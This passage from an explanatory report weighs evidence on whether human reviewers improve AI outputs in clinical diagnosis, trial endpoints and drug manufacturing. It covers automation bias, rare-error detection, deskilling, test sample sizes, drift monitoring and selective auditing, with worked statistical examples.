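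The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and newer studies with language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians took part, and that access to the model barely changed their scores, although the model alone scored much higher than the physicians.

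Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 70 US physicians. This time the clinicians did a good deal better with the model, but neither way of using it produced a higher score than the model achieved alone.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compares the three arrangements on five cases, too few to show much. The table includes those results and two examples that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

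| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, total score | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |

*The figures from Goh and colleagues are medians. The differences between the model alone and the combination in the last two rows could be due to chance.*

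In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in a JAMA essay that once a model is consistently better than physicians, having people correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they relied on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a review of 52 clinical studies. They conceded that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs a health AI company, and another has invested in OpenAI.

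The 52 studies give the argument only moderate support. Medical Economics quotes the review as finding that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, not that physicians made the AI's results worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what seems to be the same review and reports that teams sometimes beat both physicians alone and AI alone, though less often than expected. On current evidence, it is reasonable to doubt that a reviewer will improve on the decisions of a model that outperforms them, but not to assume that every reviewer will make those decisions worse.

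### What a person has to add

A reviewer working with a model can be more accurate than either alone only if each is right in some cases where the other is wrong. Suppose both are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. At least one of them is then right in 96% of cases. A reviewer who always knew which answer to trust would reach 96%, but one who tossed a coin whenever the answers differed would stay at 80%. If both made exactly the same mistakes, the reviewer could not improve on 80% by choosing between their answers.

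In classifying bird photographs, the model alone was wrong in 27% of cases and people working with it were wrong in 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the model's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people's skill at identifying birds also made them good at judging when to trust themselves over the model. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were only slightly more accurate than chance, and their changes to the model's answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

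Reviewers can also be too sceptical of a model. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI model outperformed 78% of them on one common measure, but its help didn't raise their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that they gave the model's output too little weight. They gained most when they were uncertain and the model was confident, and did worse when the model was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the study, proposed that the model read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

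This is a form of review by exception, and there is little evidence for dividing work this way in general. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain across the three was small and could easily have been due to chance.

For the liver medicine, an investigator may know that a technician replaced a filling nozzle the night before a fault, while the language model sees only the batch record. The investigator could use that knowledge to spot a wrong explanation. A pathologist looking at the same digital slide as AIM-NASH has less to add, apart from experience with unusual tissue. Pathologists may also reject a score only if they differ from it by two points, which keeps both c and f close to zero, whatever their skill.

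### Faults that hardly ever occur

As a model improves, its remaining errors become rarer and therefore harder to find. In visual search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people stop looking sooner and partly because they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

A simple model of an inspector shows why this happens even to someone with perfect concentration. Suppose the inspector's suspicion of a vial can be written as a number. It averages 0 for good vials and 2 for defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The inspector rejects vials above a cut-off. If a share p of the vials is defective, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes overall is

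1 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 2

| Defective vials | Defects missed | Good vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The inspector's eyesight is the same in every row. When almost every vial is good, a slightly suspicious one is still probably good, so an inspector who wants to be right as often as possible lets it pass. Real inspectors don't calculate a cut-off and probably don't move it this far, but a factory that criticises them for rejecting good vials encourages them to let more suspicious ones pass.

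If a missed defect were treated as 99 times as serious as a wasted vial, the cut-off for the last row would return to 1. The inspector would then miss 16% of the defects and reject 16% of the good vials. Most factories would find that expensive, which is one reason to send only doubtful vials to a second stage.

The problem is much worse for someone who checks vials that a good machine has already accepted. If one vial in 1,000 is defective and the machine catches 95% of them, about one in 20,000 accepted vials is defective. At ten seconds per vial, an inspector would encounter a defective one every 56 hours or so, on average. Detection rates from a Knapp test, whose kit contains far more defects than a normal batch, may not hold when defects are this rare.

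The model's answer can also change where people look. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a cancer case was clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A reviewer who sees "no defect" beside an image might never look at the spot where the defect is.

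### Skill after working with AI

Reviewers also need to keep the skills that let them find errors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find polyps. The centres used the system on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

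The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

The study was observational, though, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out every other cause. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against blaming AI alone.

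The doctors in the study performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months afterwards, counting those with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. If the clinics were that much busier, the doctors may have had less time to look. They may also have made less effort on days when the system was off, which would be a change in habit more than a loss of skill.

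The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it's unclear whether the doctors missed the growths that matter most. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a different colonoscopy study reassuring and points to learning rather than a loss of skill.

In routine care, some loss of doctors' unaided skill might be acceptable if the AI is always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The loss is more serious for a reviewer, whose job is to notice what the model missed. If pathologists stop scoring biopsies without AIM-NASH, fewer may be able to tell when it is wrong.

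### Remedies that researchers have tried

One way to keep people's judgment independent is to have them judge a case before they see the model's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 physicians did this, while 27 saw the model's analysis first. Those who judged first averaged 82% and the others 85%. The difference could be due to chance, since the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But the physicians who saw the model's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

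When the physician judged first, the model received the physician's answers with the case and, unexpectedly, often repeated them, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A company that wants independent opinions from a reviewer and a model therefore has to hide each one's answers from the other.

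The trial contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether judging a case before seeing the model's analysis helps people catch a wrong output. In the group that judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the analysis.

Explanations and confidence scores have not helped much so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points of diagnostic accuracy lost to the biased model, and that gain could have been due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the same result.

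A warning from outside the model looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

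The trial can't show which of the two aids helped. The traffic light in effect reflects three other models' assessments of ChatGPT's answer, and those models may detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three missed the same error as ChatGPT, the light would turn green on a wrong answer and might make the physician trust that answer more. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made on its own would better indicate how the method could perform in a manufacturing plant.

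Training has had mixed results. The physicians in the 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course and were still misled. KAUST reports another randomised trial in which AI training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, so a course may teach people to get more from a good model without protecting them from a bad answer. Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, but his experiment didn't test this. These trials therefore don't support the main practical argument for making a named person responsible for every output.

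Companies could also mix outputs with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. This would make errors less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and would measure c directly. If a reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 80%, with a confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The company would have to make the planted errors resemble the model's own and remove all of them from the real record afterwards.

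A second reader might catch what the first one missed, but less often than one would hope. If each reader catches 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, two readers together catch 84%. But if half of the errors are obvious enough for everyone to catch, and each reader has a 20% chance of catching each of the others, each still catches 60% on average, but the two together catch only 68%. Readers who have both seen the same persuasive draft are probably closer to the second case.

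### From hospital diagnosis to trials and factories

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, notes that the evidence is concentrated in diagnostic interpretation and mostly measures short-term performance on a task. Pathologists who score trial biopsies do similar work, so the results should apply to them fairly well. The work of quality staff in a factory differs in several ways, some of which might make them better at catching a model's errors than the reviewers studied, and others worse.

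Errors were far more common in the experiments than they should be in a validated system. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main mammography set and half of the recommendations in the physicians' trials were wrong. Reviewers in practice will see fewer errors, so they will miss fewer in total, but they may miss a larger share of the errors they see.

The participants also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists may have been less careful than in daily work. A Qualified Person whose name is on the batch certificate has more reason to check. But a person who has approved several hundred good drafts in a row may be less alert than a volunteer in a short experiment.

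One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied a language model's reports wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's report with notes by those who had not, and an automatic classifier could hardly tell them apart. This doesn't show whether the doctors noticed mistakes in the reports.

Quality staff can gather facts that the model lacks, which participants in most of the experiments could not do. In a written case, the physician and the model have the same facts, so the physician can contribute only better reasoning. An investigator at a plant can also inspect the machine, question the operator or run another test. An investigator who does these things, rather than just reading the draft, is more likely to improve on the model.

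Drafting also differs from choosing a diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose between fixed options, but a small gain when they created something, such as text or images. The gain was not statistically significant on its own, though its difference from the losses was. Assuming the same gain for quality records would be risky, because a well-written record can still give the wrong cause.

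For clinical trials, the closest randomised evidence concerns enrolment. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, in much less time. The result supports using the model to save work, but it doesn't show how often staff caught the model's mistakes.

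None of these experiments tested how quality staff or readers of trial endpoints handle a model's errors. For endpoint readers, a useful study would compare the model alone, pathologists alone, and pathologists who could change any score after seeing the model's. It would judge all three against a panel that had seen neither the model's scores nor the pathologists'. PathAI's study of AIM-NASH did nearly all of this, but its pathologists weren't free to change scores by one point.

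To test whether quality staff catch a model's errors, researchers could take closed investigations whose true cause the plant later confirmed, have a language model write them up, and put a wrong cause into a few of the drafts. They would need about 80 planted errors in each group to distinguish reviewers who catch 80% of such errors from reviewers who catch 60%. With one error in every 50 drafts, each group would have to review around 4,000 drafts, which would probably take several companies working together. A higher error rate would reduce the number of drafts needed but make the reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work.

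## Whether testing and monitoring can replace case-by-case review

Before a manufacturer stops reviewing every output, it needs evidence that the model is rarely wrong and a way to notice if it gets worse. Both depend on counting errors, and because a good model makes very few, the manufacturer has to check many outputs to estimate the error rate.

### What a clean test proves

If the vial camera for the liver medicine misses a share p of defective vials, the chance that it catches all n defective vials in a test is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a test without a miss the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report that none of their patients had a certain complication.

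Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the exact number of trials:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 0.2% of defective vials, a company must test it on about 1,500 defective vials without a miss. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Good vials don't count because they have no defects to miss. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, collecting 3,000 defective vials would take about 300 batches of 10,000, and someone would have to find them without the model's help.

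Companies therefore make test kits, but running a small kit many times doesn't make up for having few vials. Inspecting 60 defective vials 50 times each gives 3,000 results, but the formula assumes independent trials, and a camera that can't pick up the crack in one vial will probably miss it in most of the 50 runs. For defects that aren't in the kit, 60 different vials support a limit of about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

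A good model may also well fail a test that allows no misses. If the camera's true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 defective vials without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) advises testers to choose a test size that limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. To give this camera an 80% chance of passing, the company would need more than 19,000 defective vials and could allow up to 12 misses.

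Testing subgroups takes more work because draft Annex 22 calls for enough examples in each one. If 3,000 defective vials are split equally among six types of defect, a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate for each type is below 0.6%. For a rare type with 20 examples, the limit is 14%. If the company calculates a separate 95% limit for each of ten subgroups, the chance that all ten limits are correct may be as low as 60%.

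A manufacturer can always miss fewer defective vials by rejecting more vials, including some good ones. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues measure this trade-off in software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the cut-off just high enough to flag every under-age person in the test, then count the adults flagged by mistake. In a simulation with 1,500 under-age people, the software wrongly flagged about 23% of adults. With 600, the figure was about 29%, because one badly misjudged teenager in that sample pushed the cut-off up.

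The same method would show the maker of the liver medicine how many good vials it would have to reject to catch every defect in its kit. But choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge. The company would do better to choose the cut-off on one set of vials and test it on another.

### When real use differs from the test

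The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of defects. Suppose a camera misses 1% of glass fragments and 4% of fibres. If the test kit contains equal numbers of both, the measured miss rate is 2.5%. But if nine out of ten real defects are fibres, the true miss rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.7%. A company that knows the real mix can reweight its results without running a new test.

Reweighting test results can't account for types of error that never appeared in the test, but the results can be used to estimate how common such errors are. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of error types that appeared exactly once, because many one-off errors suggest that other types haven't appeared yet. If a language model drafts 1,000 deviation records and four types of error each appear in a single draft, the chance that the next draft contains a new type is roughly 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

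*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary limit would be too optimistic if the developer checked it after every test and stopped at the first good result, for the same reason that repeated looks at trial data produce false positives.

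This is probably the best available answer to the worry about unforeseen errors, but it has two limits in medicine manufacturing. It bounds how often new failures occur, but not how much harm they do. It also assumes that test cases resemble real use. Li and colleagues extend it to known differences between the two, but it doesn't cover a change nobody has noticed.

### Review and testing on the same outputs

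In a hypothetical example, a camera accepts 10,000 vials, 200 of which are defective. A reviewer checks every vial and wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,800 good ones, which adds 98 errors.

| | Camera's errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Reviewer catches 20% | 160 | 98 | 258 |

The reviewer has to catch at least 49% of the camera's errors to reduce the total number of errors. Some published catch rates are above that figure and others are below it.

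Now suppose that further tests trace 50 of the 200 errors to one cause, such as glare from a new type of glass, and the developers fix it. Without review, 150 errors remain, fewer than with the original camera and the better reviewer. Adding that reviewer to the improved camera would leave 60 of its errors and add about 98 new ones, for a total of about 158, so by this count better testing has made the review slightly harmful.

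To choose between the two, a company has to know the model's error rate, the reviewer's catch rate, how often the reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one, and how many errors further testing could remove. It could estimate the first three by having experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's or the reviewer's answers. The catch rate is the hardest of these to estimate because a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 wrong outputs. If the reviewer had caught 12 of them, the estimate of 60% would have a confidence interval from 36% to 81%. That range includes the break-even point, so the company would need a larger sample or would have to plant errors for the reviewer to find.

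If an accepted defective vial counts as 20 times as bad as a wasted good one, even the weaker reviewer is worth having. But many factories instead use reviewers to recheck vials that the machine has rejected. In that case, the machine's 200 errors are good vials among 10,000 rejects, and the reviewer mistakenly releases 98 defective vials.

| Weighted harm | Reviewer checks accepted vials | Reviewer checks rejected vials |
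|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,000 | 200 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 1,698 | 2,040 |
| Reviewer catches 20% | 3,298 | 2,120 |

*Invented figures. A defective vial that passes counts as 20, and a good vial that fails counts as 1.*

The same person with the same skill reduces the harm by more than half in one position and increases it tenfold in the other. A rule based only on whether a human is involved treats both arrangements the same.

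Review also takes time that staff could spend on testing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error means ten hours lost. If the check finds every error, it saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. If it finds only 60% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 7.5%. Errors that could injure patients are much more serious. If one counts as 1,000 hours, the break-even rate falls to 0.075%, still assuming the check finds 60% of errors. The result depends so heavily on how many hours an error counts as that a company should probably write that number down before deciding how much to review.

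*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the catch rate falls when growing AI output leaves less time to review each item. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. If the number of vials in the example doubles to 20,000 and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, the reviewer catches 160 errors instead of 120. That looks like an improvement in the monthly figures, but the number of missed errors triples from 80 to 240.

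### A fault that no single output showed

Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reviewing one output at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari described a tool that rated deviations for an unnamed client. The quality team approved each rating, and only a comparison of several months of ratings by site showed that the tool had never rated a deviation as high-risk at one packaging site, whose data had not been used to train it.

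This account comes from one consultant, who doesn't report how many deviations the tool misjudged or whether any medicine was affected. Still, a simple count could probably have exposed the problem fairly early. If one deviation in five is high-risk at comparable sites, the chance of seeing none in 14 is about 4%, and the chance of seeing none in 30 is about 0.1%. A site with 20 deviations a month would have stood out within two months. If only one in 20 is high-risk, it would take about 59 deviations, rather than 14, to raise the same level of suspicion.

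Making such a count doesn't require knowing the right answer for any deviation. But a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations than a sterile plant, so an unusual count is only a reason to reread some of the reports.

Bhandari reads draft Annex 22 as letting companies test a model less if they make the reviewer a documented part of the process and monitor that person's performance. In his experience, companies have far more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently. At his client, the reviewers seem to have approved the wrong ratings quite consistently, so consistency wouldn't have been enough.

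### Which checks find which errors

Companies can combine four kinds of check, each with different blind spots:

| Check | Finds most easily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Case review | Outputs that conflict with something the reviewer knows | Plausible errors and patterns across many outputs |
| Random audit | Fairly common errors of any kind | Rare errors |
| Trends by subgroup | A persistent fault at one site or in one product | Isolated errors and faults that affect every subgroup equally |
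| Input-drift alarm | New equipment, materials or patients | Errors on familiar inputs |

Review by exception also needs a random audit, because the AI can fail to flag a record that needs review. In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action), consultant Kayla Britt describes an AI agent that checks batch records and sends only the exceptions to quality staff. In her example, the agent compares a result with a limit that is approved and current but meant for a different strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the agent doesn't flag the record, and the quality unit approves the batch.

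An auditor who picked that record at random and looked up the right limit would find the error. Better exception rules wouldn't help, because the agent would still apply them to the wrong document. Britt doesn't present the example as a real incident.

A simulation of US food-assistance payments supports the same conclusion. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only the cases that an AI system flagged with also doing some ordinary review of the rest. When the system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with flags alone and 25 with the combination. Even a system that flagged all of those errors would miss the types it couldn't detect, which only ordinary review could find. The numbers won't carry over to a factory, but ordinary review should also find errors there that an AI system misses.

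### How many outputs to audit

A random audit of 500 of the 10,000 outputs in the invented example would find about ten of the 200 errors. The company could then estimate an error rate of 2%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.7%, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 6%. But if the model is wrong in only one output in 1,000, most audits of 500 will find no errors, and most will find at most one even if the rate doubles. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at the original rate, the company would have to audit about 3,000 outputs. Rare errors are therefore a problem for monitoring just as they are for testing before use.

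A company can use its auditors more efficiently by sending them the doubtful outputs first. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a method with three parts:

1. An expert checks every output with a confidence score below a threshold.
2. The expert also checks a small random share of the outputs above it, say 5%.
3. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises, so that the expert sees more outputs. Each error found this way stands for about 20 that nobody checked, so it moves the threshold much further than an error among the doubtful outputs, which lowers it slightly.

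The method is meant to keep the share of errors the expert does not catch near a chosen target, such as 10%. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are misleading, which makes the method attractive for language models, but the company has to check more when the scores are poor.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, however. The expected share of escaped errors can differ from the target by up to

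(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / number of errors

The step size controls how fast the threshold moves. With a step size of 0.1 and a spot-check rate of 5%, the gap between the share and its target is at most 30 divided by the number of errors. That is one percentage point after 3,000 errors and 15 points after 200. After 20 errors, the limit exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. A factory with a good model might wait years for enough errors to benefit from this guarantee, though Gibbs and colleagues offer a different measure for rare errors.

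They also assume that the expert corrects every error that reaches review. If 90% of the errors reach an expert who catches only 60% of them, the company corrects 54% of all errors and 46% remain. Selective auditing reduces reviewers' work, but it relies on them catching the errors in the outputs they do check.

### Evidence on drift

A model that passed its test can later make more errors even if the model itself has not changed. The inputs may differ from those in the test, for example after a supplier switches to a different glass. The correct answer for the same input may also change, for example when a manufacturer tightens its limit for particle size. An alarm that compares new images with old ones could detect the first kind of change but not the second.

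The best published experiment on drift alarms comes from hospitals. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a model used to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. The model's average performance barely changed when the pandemic began, but an alarm based on the images and the model's outputs detected the change in the data, with some delay.

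The result supports monitoring the inputs as well as the error rate. But the alarm detected a real change in the patients while the model's average accuracy stayed about the same, so drift does not necessarily mean harm. A plant with a very sensitive alarm might spend a lot of time investigating harmless changes.

Average performance can also hide damage. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospitals in their data, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. A company-wide average could similarly have hidden the packaging site in Bhandari's account.

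Alarms need a lot of data. In another test, the researchers increased the share of men among the patients. With 4,000 images, the alarm gave a statistically significant signal only after a 40% increase, and with 500 images it never gave one. If similar numbers applied elsewhere, a filling line that inspects 300 vials a minute would have enough images in about 13 minutes, but a MASH trial with 900 patients and two biopsies each would never have enough.

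Adding up small differences over time makes gradual changes easier to detect. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes cumulative-sum charts, which factories have long used for this. Suppose a camera normally rejects 2% of the vials in each batch of 10,000, and the rate slowly rises to 2.2%. An alarm that goes off when any single batch exceeds 2.42% would take about 15 batches to detect the change. A chart that adds up how far each batch is above or below 2.1%, resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative, and triggers an alarm when the sum reaches 0.56 percentage points would take about six.

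The reject rate is a poor measure of how many defective vials the camera misses. If one vial in 1,000 is defective and the camera starts missing half of them, its reject rate falls from 2% to 1.95%. Ordinary chance variation between batches is nearly three times as large as that drop.

There is very little public evidence on how models deployed in medicine factories perform over time. *In-line Raman spectroscopy real-time glucose prediction method* describes a model that estimates glucose levels during commercial production of a pneumococcal vaccine. Software checks every prediction for signs of unusual data, and staff compare the model with a laboratory analyser after risky changes such as replacing the probe. The model's typical error was 0.94 grams per litre across 21 samples from three commercial batches.

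This arrangement is sensible, and it is encouraging that the manufacturer published the comparison. But 21 samples can show only that the model works in ordinary conditions. Even if none had a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 13%.

According to the trade magazine Spectroscopy, regulators expect the near-infrared models used in real-time release to need updates, and want companies to plan for changes in process, composition or manufacturing site. This suggests that drift is routine in these models, but doesn't show how often it has led to a wrong release. Nobody seems to have published failure rates for cameras that inspect vials using trained models, or for endpoint-scoring models in ongoing trials.

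Experience in hospitals suggests that companies may not monitor AI thoroughly unless they have to. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Medicine factories may well do better, because they already have quality systems and inspectors.

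Dropping case-by-case review can also remove the data that monitoring needs. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, explains that hospitals can't calculate a model's sensitivity in real time, and suggests comparing its output with the radiologist's final report instead. Without case-by-case review, most scans would have no such report. The comparison would also overstate the model's accuracy if radiologists saw its output before reading the scan. A company that gives up full review should therefore still have people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

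### Errors found after the harm

The usual objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds errors too late. Patients may have already received the medicine by the time a chart signals a problem. Dolin and colleagues make this point about hospitals, where significant harm may occur before clinicians notice that a model's performance has declined.

Case-by-case review can stop an error before anyone acts on it, but reviewers miss some errors and may keep missing the same kind indefinitely. Suppose a fault causes 20 wrong outputs in every batch. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets eight through each time. Monitoring alone lets all 20 through until it detects the fault, so if detection takes six batches, 120 errors get through. The reviewer lets through the same number after 15 batches. If the reviewer never notices the pattern, as at Bhandari's client, monitoring lets fewer errors through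 in the long run. Neither method is good enough for a fault so serious that even one affected batch is too many.

Manufacturers have an advantage because finished batches wait for release. The quality unit or the Qualified Person can review a batch's reject rate, audit results and drift alarms before deciding whether to release it, so monitoring can catch a problem within a batch before it ships. Slow drift across batches is harder to catch in time. If the alarm takes six batches to trigger and the company still has only the last two in its warehouse, four have already shipped, and a recall can't recover vials that patients have used.

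A company can also delay relying on the model. *First-Principles and Empirical Approaches to Predicting In Vitro Dissolution* describes two ways to introduce a model that predicts how quickly tablets dissolve. Some manufacturers use a validated model to release batches from the start. Others first run it alongside the traditional laboratory test, which they can drop once the two have agreed often enough.

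One way to define "often enough" is a sequential probability ratio test, which after every batch updates the odds that the model is good. Suppose a good model agrees with the laboratory on 99% of batches and a bad one on 90%. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each disagreement divides them by ten. Starting from even odds, the company needs 31 agreements in a row to reach odds of 19 to 1, and one disagreement cancels the gain from about 24 agreements. During this period the company pays for both methods, but patients are as well protected as before because the laboratory result still decides.

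In trials, whether monitoring can replace case-by-case review depends largely on whether the decision can be undone. If a biopsy model is faulty, the sponsor still has the slides, and a blinded panel can score them again. But a dose can't be taken back, so in FDA's Drug A example, an alarm triggered by the first bad outcome comes too late for the participant the model sent home.

The sponsor of Drug A could also run the model in parallel, keeping everyone in hospital for 24 hours and recording whom the model would have sent home. If none of 50 participants in that group had the reaction, the sponsor could be 95% confident only that the group's true risk was below about 6%. To show that the risk was below 1%, it would need about 300 such participants with no reactions, more than many early trials enrol in total. Until it had that many, it would need another check on the people it sent home.
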